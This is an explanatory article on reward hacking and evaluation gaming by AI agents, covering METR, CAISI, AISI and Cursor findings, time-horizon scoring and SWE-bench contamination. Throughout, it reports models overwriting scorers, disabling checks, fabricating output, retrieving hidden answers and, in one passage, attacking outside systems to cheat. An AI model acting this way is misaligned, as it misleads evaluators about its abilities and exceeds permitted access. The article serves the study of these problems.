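# Reward hacking and evaluation gaming by AI models, and contamination between repeated test runs

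## What reward hacking is and why evaluators repeat their tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score or reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program attempts a task many times and a reward signal strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Researchers also apply it to finished AI models that cheat on tests. Developers and governments use those tests to judge what a model can do, and a model that passes a programming test by finding the answer key has not shown that it can program.

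Evaluators usually run a model on the same task several times, because it may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. They then average the results, assuming that the attempts do not affect one another. But a model with access to a command line or a browser can leave behind files, notes or changed settings that carry over into later attempts.

### One coding task from start to score

An evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI model to measure what it can do or tends to do. Recent problems with evaluations mostly involve agents, models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line.

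Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The prompt describes the bug and asks for a fix. The environment is a computer, usually a disposable virtual one, that holds the code and the tools. The agent reads files, edits the login code, runs some tests and reports that it has finished. The transcript records all of this, including messages, tool calls, tool outputs and, where the developer makes it available, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before or between actions. In the simplest version, the scorer is a program that runs two tests, one with an empty password and one with no password at all, and gives a 1 if the system refuses both and a 0 otherwise. A run is the whole sequence from prompt to score.

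Scorers can also be people, or other AI models working from a written rubric. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, since agents often find valid approaches that nobody foresaw. This is sensible, but a scorer that looks only at the finished code cannot distinguish a login system repaired to keep out anyone without a password, as the designer wanted, from one that recognises the two test cases and refuses only those.

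### Four overlapping terms

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective but misses the outcome its author wanted. Reward hacking means nearly the same thing, but Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some researchers reserve the term for exploits during training, while others use it for exploiting any scoring system at any time. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses the broader sense. However, it cautions in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, so its cheating there is evidence of a habit learned in training.

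Evaluators increasingly call misbehaviour on tests "cheating", but they define it differently. METR (2026), assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, counted as cheating any gain in performance from exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes to reach its goal by a shortcut, and the label does not imply intent to deceive. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), audited its own test logs in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In that audit, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built, to solve the task in a way that undermines the measurement.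 NIST's *Background* to the audit bases the judgement on what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the prompt forbade or what the model understood.

One case from CAISI's logs shows how the definitions differ. OpenAI's GPT-4o had to disable a test server by exploiting a particular known flaw. It flooded the server with meaningless data instead, and the scorer recorded a success because it checked only whether the server still responded. CAISI counts this as cheating because the task was meant to measure skill at exploiting that flaw. Under AISI's definition, whether it was cheating depends on whether the task's scope or rules excluded flooding.

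The organisations also treat failed attempts to cheat differently. AISI reports how often models try to cheat, whereas CAISI's headline percentages cover only runs in which cheating produced a pass. In 2025, METR even counted runs in which the agent wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR reasoned that training had probably instilled the habit, but conceded that the label was debatable. Cheating rates from different organisations therefore cannot be compared without checking what each one counted.

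Evaluation gaming is broader than all of these. It covers any behaviour by the tested model that makes its score too high or too low as a measure of what the test is meant to assess. A model that deliberately underperforms is therefore gaming its evaluation, even though it takes no shortcut to a pass. A run scored as a success is a cheated pass if it depended on cheating and an honest pass if it did not.

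### Four kinds of exploit

Exploits differ in what the agent acts on:

- Finding the answer: given a hacking puzzle whose solution was a secret string, OpenAI's GPT-5 found a walkthrough online and submitted the string it contained, as CAISI discovered.
- Fitting the visible checks: OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a built-in check in a software library fail, and in CAISI's logs it switched the check off.
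- Interfering with the scorer: in a programming-contest task that METR ran, OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that judged its answers with one that always reported success.
- Misleading a grader about how the result was reached: Claude Sonnet 3.7, in a data-entry test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, found that an article it had to summarise was missing, invented a summary in the required format and filed it as genuine.

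CAISI uses only two classes. "Solution contamination" corresponds to finding the answer, and "grader gaming" covers most of the rest. A real run can fall into more than one class under either scheme. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, the model returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and it also prevented the scorer from measuring the true running time.

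### From a boat race to language models

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. It described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress towards the finish. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected around 60 such examples. In one, a robot arm that earned reward for the height of a red block's underside flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated hand fooled its human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object it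 was supposed to grasp. METR contrasts the boat program, which had no concept of a race and so could not know what its designers wanted, with current language models, which can usually describe the intended solution but may use a different one anyway.

### How training strengthens a hack

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming problem during reinforcement learning. Two solve it, six alter the tests so that any program passes, and 92 fail. The scorer gives all eight passes the same reward. The training algorithm receives only the reward for each attempt, so it adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in all eight more likely. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts are hacks, so most of the adjustment favours hacking. In the next batch, more attempts alter the tests and receive an even larger share of the reward, and the cycle repeats.

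For this loop to start, the model has to stumble on a working hack at least occasionally, and honest success has to be rare enough that training reinforces the hack more. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reproduced both conditions on a small scale by training two small open models on medium and hard coding problems and letting them rewrite the tests. The models earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. At first they rewrote the tests often but badly, and their own solutions still failed. Honest solutions stayed rare because the problems were too hard for them. Then the models hit on tests that pass trivially, and successful hacking dominated the rest of training. The experimenters left the loophole open on purpose, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how often it operates in commercial training.

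There is similar evidence from larger models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of openly available models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in eight settings where the score could be gamed. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere, which is consistent with the training having included coding problems. Some of the rise may reflect greater competence, since the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The experiment also cannot distinguish the effect of directly rewarding hacks in training from that of a general style of reasoning that makes hacks easier to find.

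Reward hacking does not strictly require reinforcement learning. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) argues that training on any proxy can lead to it. He cites a model that was trained on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The model had learned which hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and its accuracy fell on scans from unfamiliar places.

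### Three kinds of contamination

A test can also go wrong because information reaches the model that should not have, and it matters when that happens.

Training-data contamination happens before the test, when benchmark questions or their answers get into the text a model learns from. The model can then recall answers it should have to work out. The usual defence is to keep the test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that withholds its test data from developers for this reason.

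Solution contamination happens when a model can find the answer during the test. The answer may be on the web, or the designers may have left it in the test environment by accident. CAISI, for example, realised that agents had discovered a puzzle's secret string in a configuration file. This can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model and therefore absent from its training data. According to NIST, the evaluator Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers with search tools, and performance dropped by about 15 percent once it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

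Run-to-run contamination occurs when something left behind by an earlier test run changes what happens in a later one. Anthropic saw this in some of its internal evaluations, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that previous runs had left in the code repository. Starting every run in a clean environment would have prevented this leak, but keeping the test data secret and blocking internet access would not have, because the tested model itself created the leak.

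### Why evaluators repeat runs

A model normally picks each word partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can change what the agent does later. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. They tested three models in two software frameworks at two randomness settings, and ran each combination through the full benchmark ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the randomness to zero did not help, because rounding and the way servers group requests still introduce differences. An improvement of two or three points in a single pass through the benchmark may therefore be luck.

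Results vary between runs more on some tests than on others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

From repeated runs evaluators compute three main quantities. The success rate, or pass@1, is the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits cases where one good answer is enough. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, which matters for a service that customers use every day. If each run on a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

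pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.75 and three runs, the agent succeeds at least once about 98 percent of the time and in all three runs about 42 percent of the time. A benchmark score averages these values over tasks of unequal difficulty, so they cannot be calculated from the average success rate alone. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had a success rate of 34.4 percent. If every task had offered that same chance, the agent would have solved about 88 percent of them at least once in five tries. It actually solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent all five times, because it could solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

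Repeating a test also reduces the uncertainty in its average score. That uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues that follows this rule, with about 9 runs needed to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

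This arithmetic assumes that runs are independent, meaning that once the agent, the task and the starting conditions are fixed, the result of one run does not change the chances of another. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task, the probability of ten independent passes in a row is one in ten billion, so anyone who saw them would rightly conclude that the agent's chance was far higher than one in ten. But if the first run leaves its solution where the other nine will find and use it, only the first run has to solve the task. The scorer would still record ten passes, but their probability would be one in ten.

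Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) point out in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* that evaluators can still calculate pass^k when runs affect one another, but the result is no longer the probability of k independent successes. They demonstrated this carry-over without an AI model by replaying fixed sequences of commands in pairs. The first run ordered a change to a stored value, and the second run's score depended on that value. When both runs shared one storage service and the change arrived late, it spoiled the second run in all 150 pairs. Giving each run separate storage removed the effect, as did waiting for the change to finish and then restoring the original value. The delays were artificial, so the count can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The public descriptions of ten agent benchmarks, which they also reviewed, don't settle that either. They found explicit evidence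 for treating runs as separate in three and only partial evidence in the other seven.

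## METR's software tasks, from o3 in 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026

METR has tested many frontier models on much the same software and AI research tasks, so its reports show how cheating's effect on the results has changed over time. In June 2025 the effect was mostly small. A year later, the estimate of one model's ability differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

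### OpenAI's o3 in 2025

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks, many of them scored pass or fail. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 hacked more than 43 times as often, or in about 30 percent of runs. It hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. These figures are for a pre-release version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released model.

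METR thinks the gap most likely arose because agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to think of bypassing it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. Differences in how METR searched for hacks may have widened the gap further. On RE-Bench, METR read every run in the three groups of tasks where suspiciously high scores had turned out to be hacks, and found many failed attempts. On HCAST, another AI model picked out runs for people to check, and METR acknowledges that it may have missed some attempts.

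In one exploit, o3 used its knowledge of how the scorer worked to skip a computationally intensive numerical task. The scorer compared the program's output with the correct answer. o3 returned an object that appeared to have the right shape and data type, which was enough to pass the preliminary checks, although it held only a single number. o3 also redefined equality for the object so that it was equal to anything. The scorer's comparison therefore always found a perfect match, and the program seemed to finish in about zero milliseconds.

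o3 described the trick openly in its output. After it had planned a different hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. (On some other tasks it reliably answered yes.) The people whom METR pays to attempt the same tasks have a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who hacked a task in the way the models do. People do have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

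If o3 knew that it was breaking the rules, a clearer instruction might have stopped it. METR tested this on one RE-Bench task by adding four different instructions to the prompt, with 20 runs for each wording, and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the rates, which correspond to these counts:

| Wording | Runs with a plan to hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
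| Original prompt | 16 (80%) |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 (95%) |
| Please do not cheat | 16 (80%) |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 (70%) |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 (70%) |

Twenty runs are too few to rank the wordings. A result of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 92 percent, so the 95 percent figure is no evidence that appealing to the designer's intentions makes hacking more likely. The experiment does show that none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour on this task. But METR had picked a task on which o3 was already prone to hack, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where hacking is rare.

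### Harder tasks in the Frontier Risk Report

METR covered the subject again in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. Part of the evidence came from MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. Some of these tasks would take a person weeks.

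On an early version of MirrorCode, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts. According to Rogero, it tried elaborate methods of stealing the grading criteria from the testing software. The figure counts attempted hacks, whether or not they led to a pass, so it doesn't measure how many of the model's successes were honest. It also isn't comparable to o3's 80 percent, which came only from first plans on a single task.

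Agents seem much more likely to cheat on difficult tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. In some long tasks that agents seemed to have completed successfully, they had cheated. Rogero likewise reports that models which do not hack ordinary tasks may start to do so on harder variants. We would expect this if agents cheat when they are stuck, since an agent that can solve a problem has less to gain from a shortcut. However, METR's collection of incidents can't show how common such behaviour is overall, because it draws on published safety documents and private reports from companies as well as METR's own tests.

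This pattern complicates measurement because cheating is most frequent on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that distinguish the newest models from their predecessors.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage and does not measure how long the model can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

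METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For most tasks, it pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their times when they succeed. It then launches six runs of the agent on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve uses the logarithm of the time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from eight to sixteen. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, then

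ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂ t.

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely. The number a is the log-odds on a one-hour task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the horizon, 2^(a/b) hours.

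A model's success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, which a single time horizon doesn't show. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The uncertainty is also large even without cheating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimates this uncertainty by resampling. METR repeatedly draws random selections of task families, tasks within them and attempts at those tasks, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the results. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the error at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models because the suite was running out of tasks that they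 fail. METR (2026) then enlarged the suite, which narrowed the ranges. But it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. Since May 2026, it has marked all horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR looks for hacks before fitting the curve. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure. gentic.news, relaying results that an observer had shared, reported that this rule affected the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the spring of 2026. The model's horizon was about 5.7 hours with hacks scored as failures, and longer with successful hacks counted.

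### GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules

The scoring rule mattered more than anything else in the data for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software, though it did not publish the rate. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes that the prompts and the exact task wording also influence how often a model cheats, so the rate might be different in another set-up.

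METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Assuming forty-hour weeks, the estimates range from less than a day and a half of human work to more than six weeks. The upper end of the interval in the middle row is over five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

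METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research work and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says that this review was meant to protect confidential material and that METR changed no conclusions because of it, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

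### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 100 runs at each of three task lengths, without cheating. It succeeds 80 times on one-hour tasks, 50 times on four-hour tasks and 20 times on sixteen-hour tasks. The log-odds of success are 1.39, 0 and −1.39. They lie on a straight line that crosses zero at four hours, so the horizon is four hours.

Now suppose the model starts to cheat on the longer tasks, and only in runs that it would otherwise have failed:

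| Human time | Honest passes | Cheated passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 16 hours | 20 | 30 | 50 |

If the evaluator counts the cheated passes as successes, the success rates become 80, 65 and 50 percent, and the log-odds become 1.39, 0.62 and 0. A least-squares line through these three points crosses zero at about 15 hours, so the model's measured horizon almost quadruples even though its ability to do the tasks without cheating has not changed. METR fits its curve to the results of many tasks, but the principle is the same.

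If the evaluator discards the cheated passes, 85 runs remain at four hours and 70 at sixteen. The success rates are then 80, 59 and 29 percent, and the horizon is about 5.6 hours. That is still too high, because every discarded run would have been an honest failure. Scoring the cheated passes as failures gives the correct horizon of four hours.

The example also shows how a small rise in the success rate can greatly increase the estimate. With cheated passes counted, the success rate on the longest tasks is 50 percent and the horizon is 15 hours. If a little more cheating raised the rate to 60 percent, the horizon would jump to about 39 hours. At 65 percent it would reach about 94 hours, although the longest task in the test takes only 16. When a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, the evaluator has to extend the line beyond the data to find where it crosses 50 percent, and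 a slightly flatter line crosses much further out. Sol's figure of over 270 hours lies far outside the range in which METR trusts its suite, so it is better read as a sign that the measurement had broken down than as an estimate.

### Which rule suits which question

Scoring cheated runs as failures gave the right horizon in the example only because the model would have failed them anyway. The same table of passes and failures could have come from a model that cheats out of habit, whether or not it could do the work. The runs in which that model didn't cheat would be a fair sample of its ability, so the right horizon would be 5.6 hours, and scoring the cheated runs as failures would give too low a figure.

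METR's finding that agents cheat more on hard tasks suggests that they cheat mostly when they are stuck, which is a reason to score those runs as failures. But on one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked every run. Scoring all of those runs as failures would give o3 zero on that task whether or not it could do it, and discarding them would leave no runs to score.

Deciding how to score cheated runs is much easier for someone who simply wants working software. To that person, a program that passes because the agent read the hidden tests is worth no more than one that fails. They need to know how often the agent delivers an honest solution, and scoring cheated runs as failures measures that without guessing what the agent would have done otherwise. METR's standard rule is easiest to defend on this reading, which treats 11.3 hours as an estimate of what Sol did honestly under METR's conditions.

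A forecaster may instead want to know what Sol could do if its developer trained the cheating away. Scoring the cheated runs as failures gives a lower limit on the success rate without cheating for each task, since the model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately. Counting them as successes gives an upper limit, since at best it would have solved them all. For Sol, the two limits are so far apart that they hardly constrain the answer. Narrowing the gap would require new evidence, such as runs of the same tasks with the loopholes closed.

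Discarding cheated runs relies on the strong assumption that, within each task, those runs had the same chance of honest success as the others. If an agent cheats when it is stuck, this assumption fails and the remaining runs overstate its ability. Replacing the discarded runs with fresh ones can introduce the same bias.

The cheating may be the most important result for assessing danger. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face and others, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given, as Rogero recounts in an overview that also cites METR's later investigation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can get around restrictions should count successful exploits. But expressing them as a time horizon makes little sense, because the human times are for doing the task as intended. An agent that steals the answer to a 40-hour task has not shown that it can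 do 40 hours of work. A separate count of exploits, with a description of how difficult each was, would be more informative.

All of these rules depend on detecting the cheating. If the reviewers in the example missed a third of the cheated passes, the horizon under the standard rule would be 5.4 hours instead of four. An estimate that treats detected cheating as failure is therefore a lower limit only if the reviewers catch nearly everything. METR took some reassurance from how overt Sol's misbehaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. In that case, undetected cheating would also lengthen horizons under the standard rule and account for part of the apparent progress.

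Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. In 2025 METR left one RE-Bench task out of its list of hacks because models often used operations that the instructions forbade, and it was unclear whether they were exploiting a lax scorer or had forgotten the rule. The definition METR applied to Sol covers strategies that the task disallows, so it seems to include such runs. METR's cheating rates from the two years are therefore not strictly comparable.

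### METR's later evaluations

METR did not publish any of the three figures as Sol's official result. Its policy is to publish a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it trusts, and in early September 2026 the update log of its public list still had no entry for Sol.

METR used other kinds of evidence to assess newer models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on the same competition task and information from Anthropic.

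The old suite was too easy for the strongest models, so cheating may not be the reason for this change. With a handful of tasks, reviewers have time to read each run closely, but a single undetected hack has more influence on the conclusion. When METR relies on a developer's own benchmark scores, it also relies on the developer to have screened those runs for cheating.

On November 20, 2026, METR published updated capability measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, because the task length at which a strong model fails half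 the time is more likely to fall within the range tested. They may also lead to more cheating if agents continue to cheat most on hard tasks.

In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. When people judge the work, an agent has no scoring program to tamper with, but it could still try to mislead the judges about what it had done.

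## Coding benchmarks where the known fix can be looked up

The tasks in one popular family of coding benchmarks are real software bugs whose fixes are already public, so an agent can pass by finding the fix instead of working it out. Several groups have run the same tasks with the loopholes open and with them closed, a comparison that METR lacked for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How a repaired bug becomes a test

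SWE-bench, the original benchmark of this kind, draws on open-source projects hosted on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Epoch AI describes each task as combining a bug report, the human-written change that fixed the bug, and two sets of tests. The first set fails until the bug is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and guards against changes that break other code. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass both sets.

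OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 such problems and selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro followed in September 2025, with 731 public tasks that need longer code changes. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), its launch paper, called the benchmark "contamination-resistant". The best models of the time solved about 23 percent of it, compared with over 70 percent of Verified.

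The model could still have access to the fixes during the test. Most software projects record their changes with Git, a program that stores a snapshot of the code at each step. To build a task, designers usually copy the whole project and return the code to its state just before the fix. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), this only changes which snapshot is shown. Later snapshots, including the one with the fix, can stay in storage until somebody deletes them.

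The fix is also on the web, on GitHub and in later releases of the software. Evaluators often leave the network open because agents need to install other packages. According to NIST, CAISI left it open for this reason, and some agents used the connection to download newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

### The history leak in SWE-bench Verified

In 2025 Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's public issue page that agents could see later snapshots of the projects they were repairing. Some had used ordinary history commands to read them. Members of the SWE-bench team replied publicly that the code they had written to hide this history had not worked. They believed that only recent models had taken advantage, in a small fraction of runs, but they had made only a quick preliminary search.

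The team then stripped the later history from the benchmark's images, the ready-made copies of each task's environment, and cleaned them further in early 2026. These dates come from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit published in June 2026 by the coding-tool company Cursor, which was itself still using older images with the leak. SWE-bench Pro had the same fault, as Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, their repair of the benchmark. In May 2026 the developer Poolside wrote in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* that solutions could be looked up, through the history or the web, in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used.

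The leak affected some models far more than others. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Pro before and after removal of the later history. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points, falling from 57.45 to 50.58 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.32. Other models' scores barely changed. Opus 4.6 had opened the snapshot containing the fix in 4.67 percent of tasks, which is less than the 6.87 points it lost, so some of its drop was probably due to chance or to another way of reading the history.

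### Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8

Cursor built an AI auditor to judge whether an agent had retrieved the known answer, and gave it 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. The auditor saw the task and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the answer in 63 percent of the successful runs. In 57 percent of all runs, the agent found the accepted change or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it nearly word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the version history.

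Sometimes an agent searched for the fix after seeing evidence in its environment that one existed. One task used a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy already included the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and searched for the solution. In a few other runs, agents also obtained the hidden tests, and one wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

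Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a sealed environment that replaced the history with a single snapshot and blocked network access except to approved package sites. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

These figures can be used to check the scoring rules that METR compared. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks with access, and the auditor judged that it had retrieved the fix in about 401 of them. Scoring those as failures would leave 236 passes, or 32 percent. But the model passed about 534 tasks in the sealed environment. Only 330 tasks lie outside the 401, so it must have solved at least 204 of the tasks whose fix it had earlier retrieved. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a frontier model that passed 351 tasks by copying solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still passed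 237 of them. METR's finding that agents cheat when stuck therefore does not apply well to this kind of benchmark, where agents often look up answers to problems they could have solved. Scoring every lookup as a failure would badly understate their ability.

A sealed score can still be too high if the model remembers fixes from its training. It can also be too low if the hidden tests require something the task never mentions, because an agent that hasn't read the fix has to guess it. Dan and colleagues counted such unstated requirements as the main defect in 141 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks. In one, the instructions led agents to report an application as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No system had solved the task in its original form, but all five systems solved it once the instructions stated the rule. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated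 that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### Differences between models

Cursor also tested more models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The table shows scores in percent, at each model's highest effort setting where it has several:

| Model | Standard | Sealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.27 |
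| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.40 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.55 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points, but the sealed score rose by only 6.0. More than half of the apparent improvement disappears when the agent can't look up the fix. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models look up fixes far more than older ones, but notes that OpenAI's models don't show the same increase.

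Other results fit the trend less well. Cursor found that closing both the history and the web changed Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point, whereas *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports a change of almost seven points from closing the history alone. Gui ran Opus 4.8 on 20 hard tasks, three times each, and saw no attempts to find the answer apart from some package queries that were a normal part of one task. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's 57 percent for the same model. However, Gui's agents could only read and plan, and had no network. Dan and colleagues tested the newer Claude Opus 5 with the network open and saw it contact code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, or 5 percent.

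Prompts may explain part of this. Cursor found that attempts became more common when it told the model to keep working without stopping, so its figure of 63 percent for Opus 4.8 depends partly on the prompt.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a coding tool, trains a model that competes with those it audited, and recommends benchmarks based on private code, such as its own CursorBench, which outsiders can't easily check. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro, and it fell from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor listed for SWE-bench Multilingual. Jain gives no figure for how often human readers agreed with the auditor, but the sealed scores don't depend on the auditor's judgement.

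### Whether looking up the fix is cheating

The usual prompt for these benchmarks tells the agent to fix the bug without specifying where the fix may come from. A programmer who suspected that a newer version had already solved the problem would be sensible to check, and an employer would be glad of the time saved. On this view, the agent did what it was asked, and the evaluator should have blocked network access or stated that looking up the fix was not allowed. METR's definition tends to support this view, since it covers strategies that the task disallows.

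The opposing view is that looking up the fix is cheating because of how the score is used. People read a SWE-bench result as a forecast of how well a model will repair bugs that nobody has repaired yet, and those bugs have no fix to look up. Under CAISI's definition, which depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, retrieving the fix is cheating regardless of the prompt.

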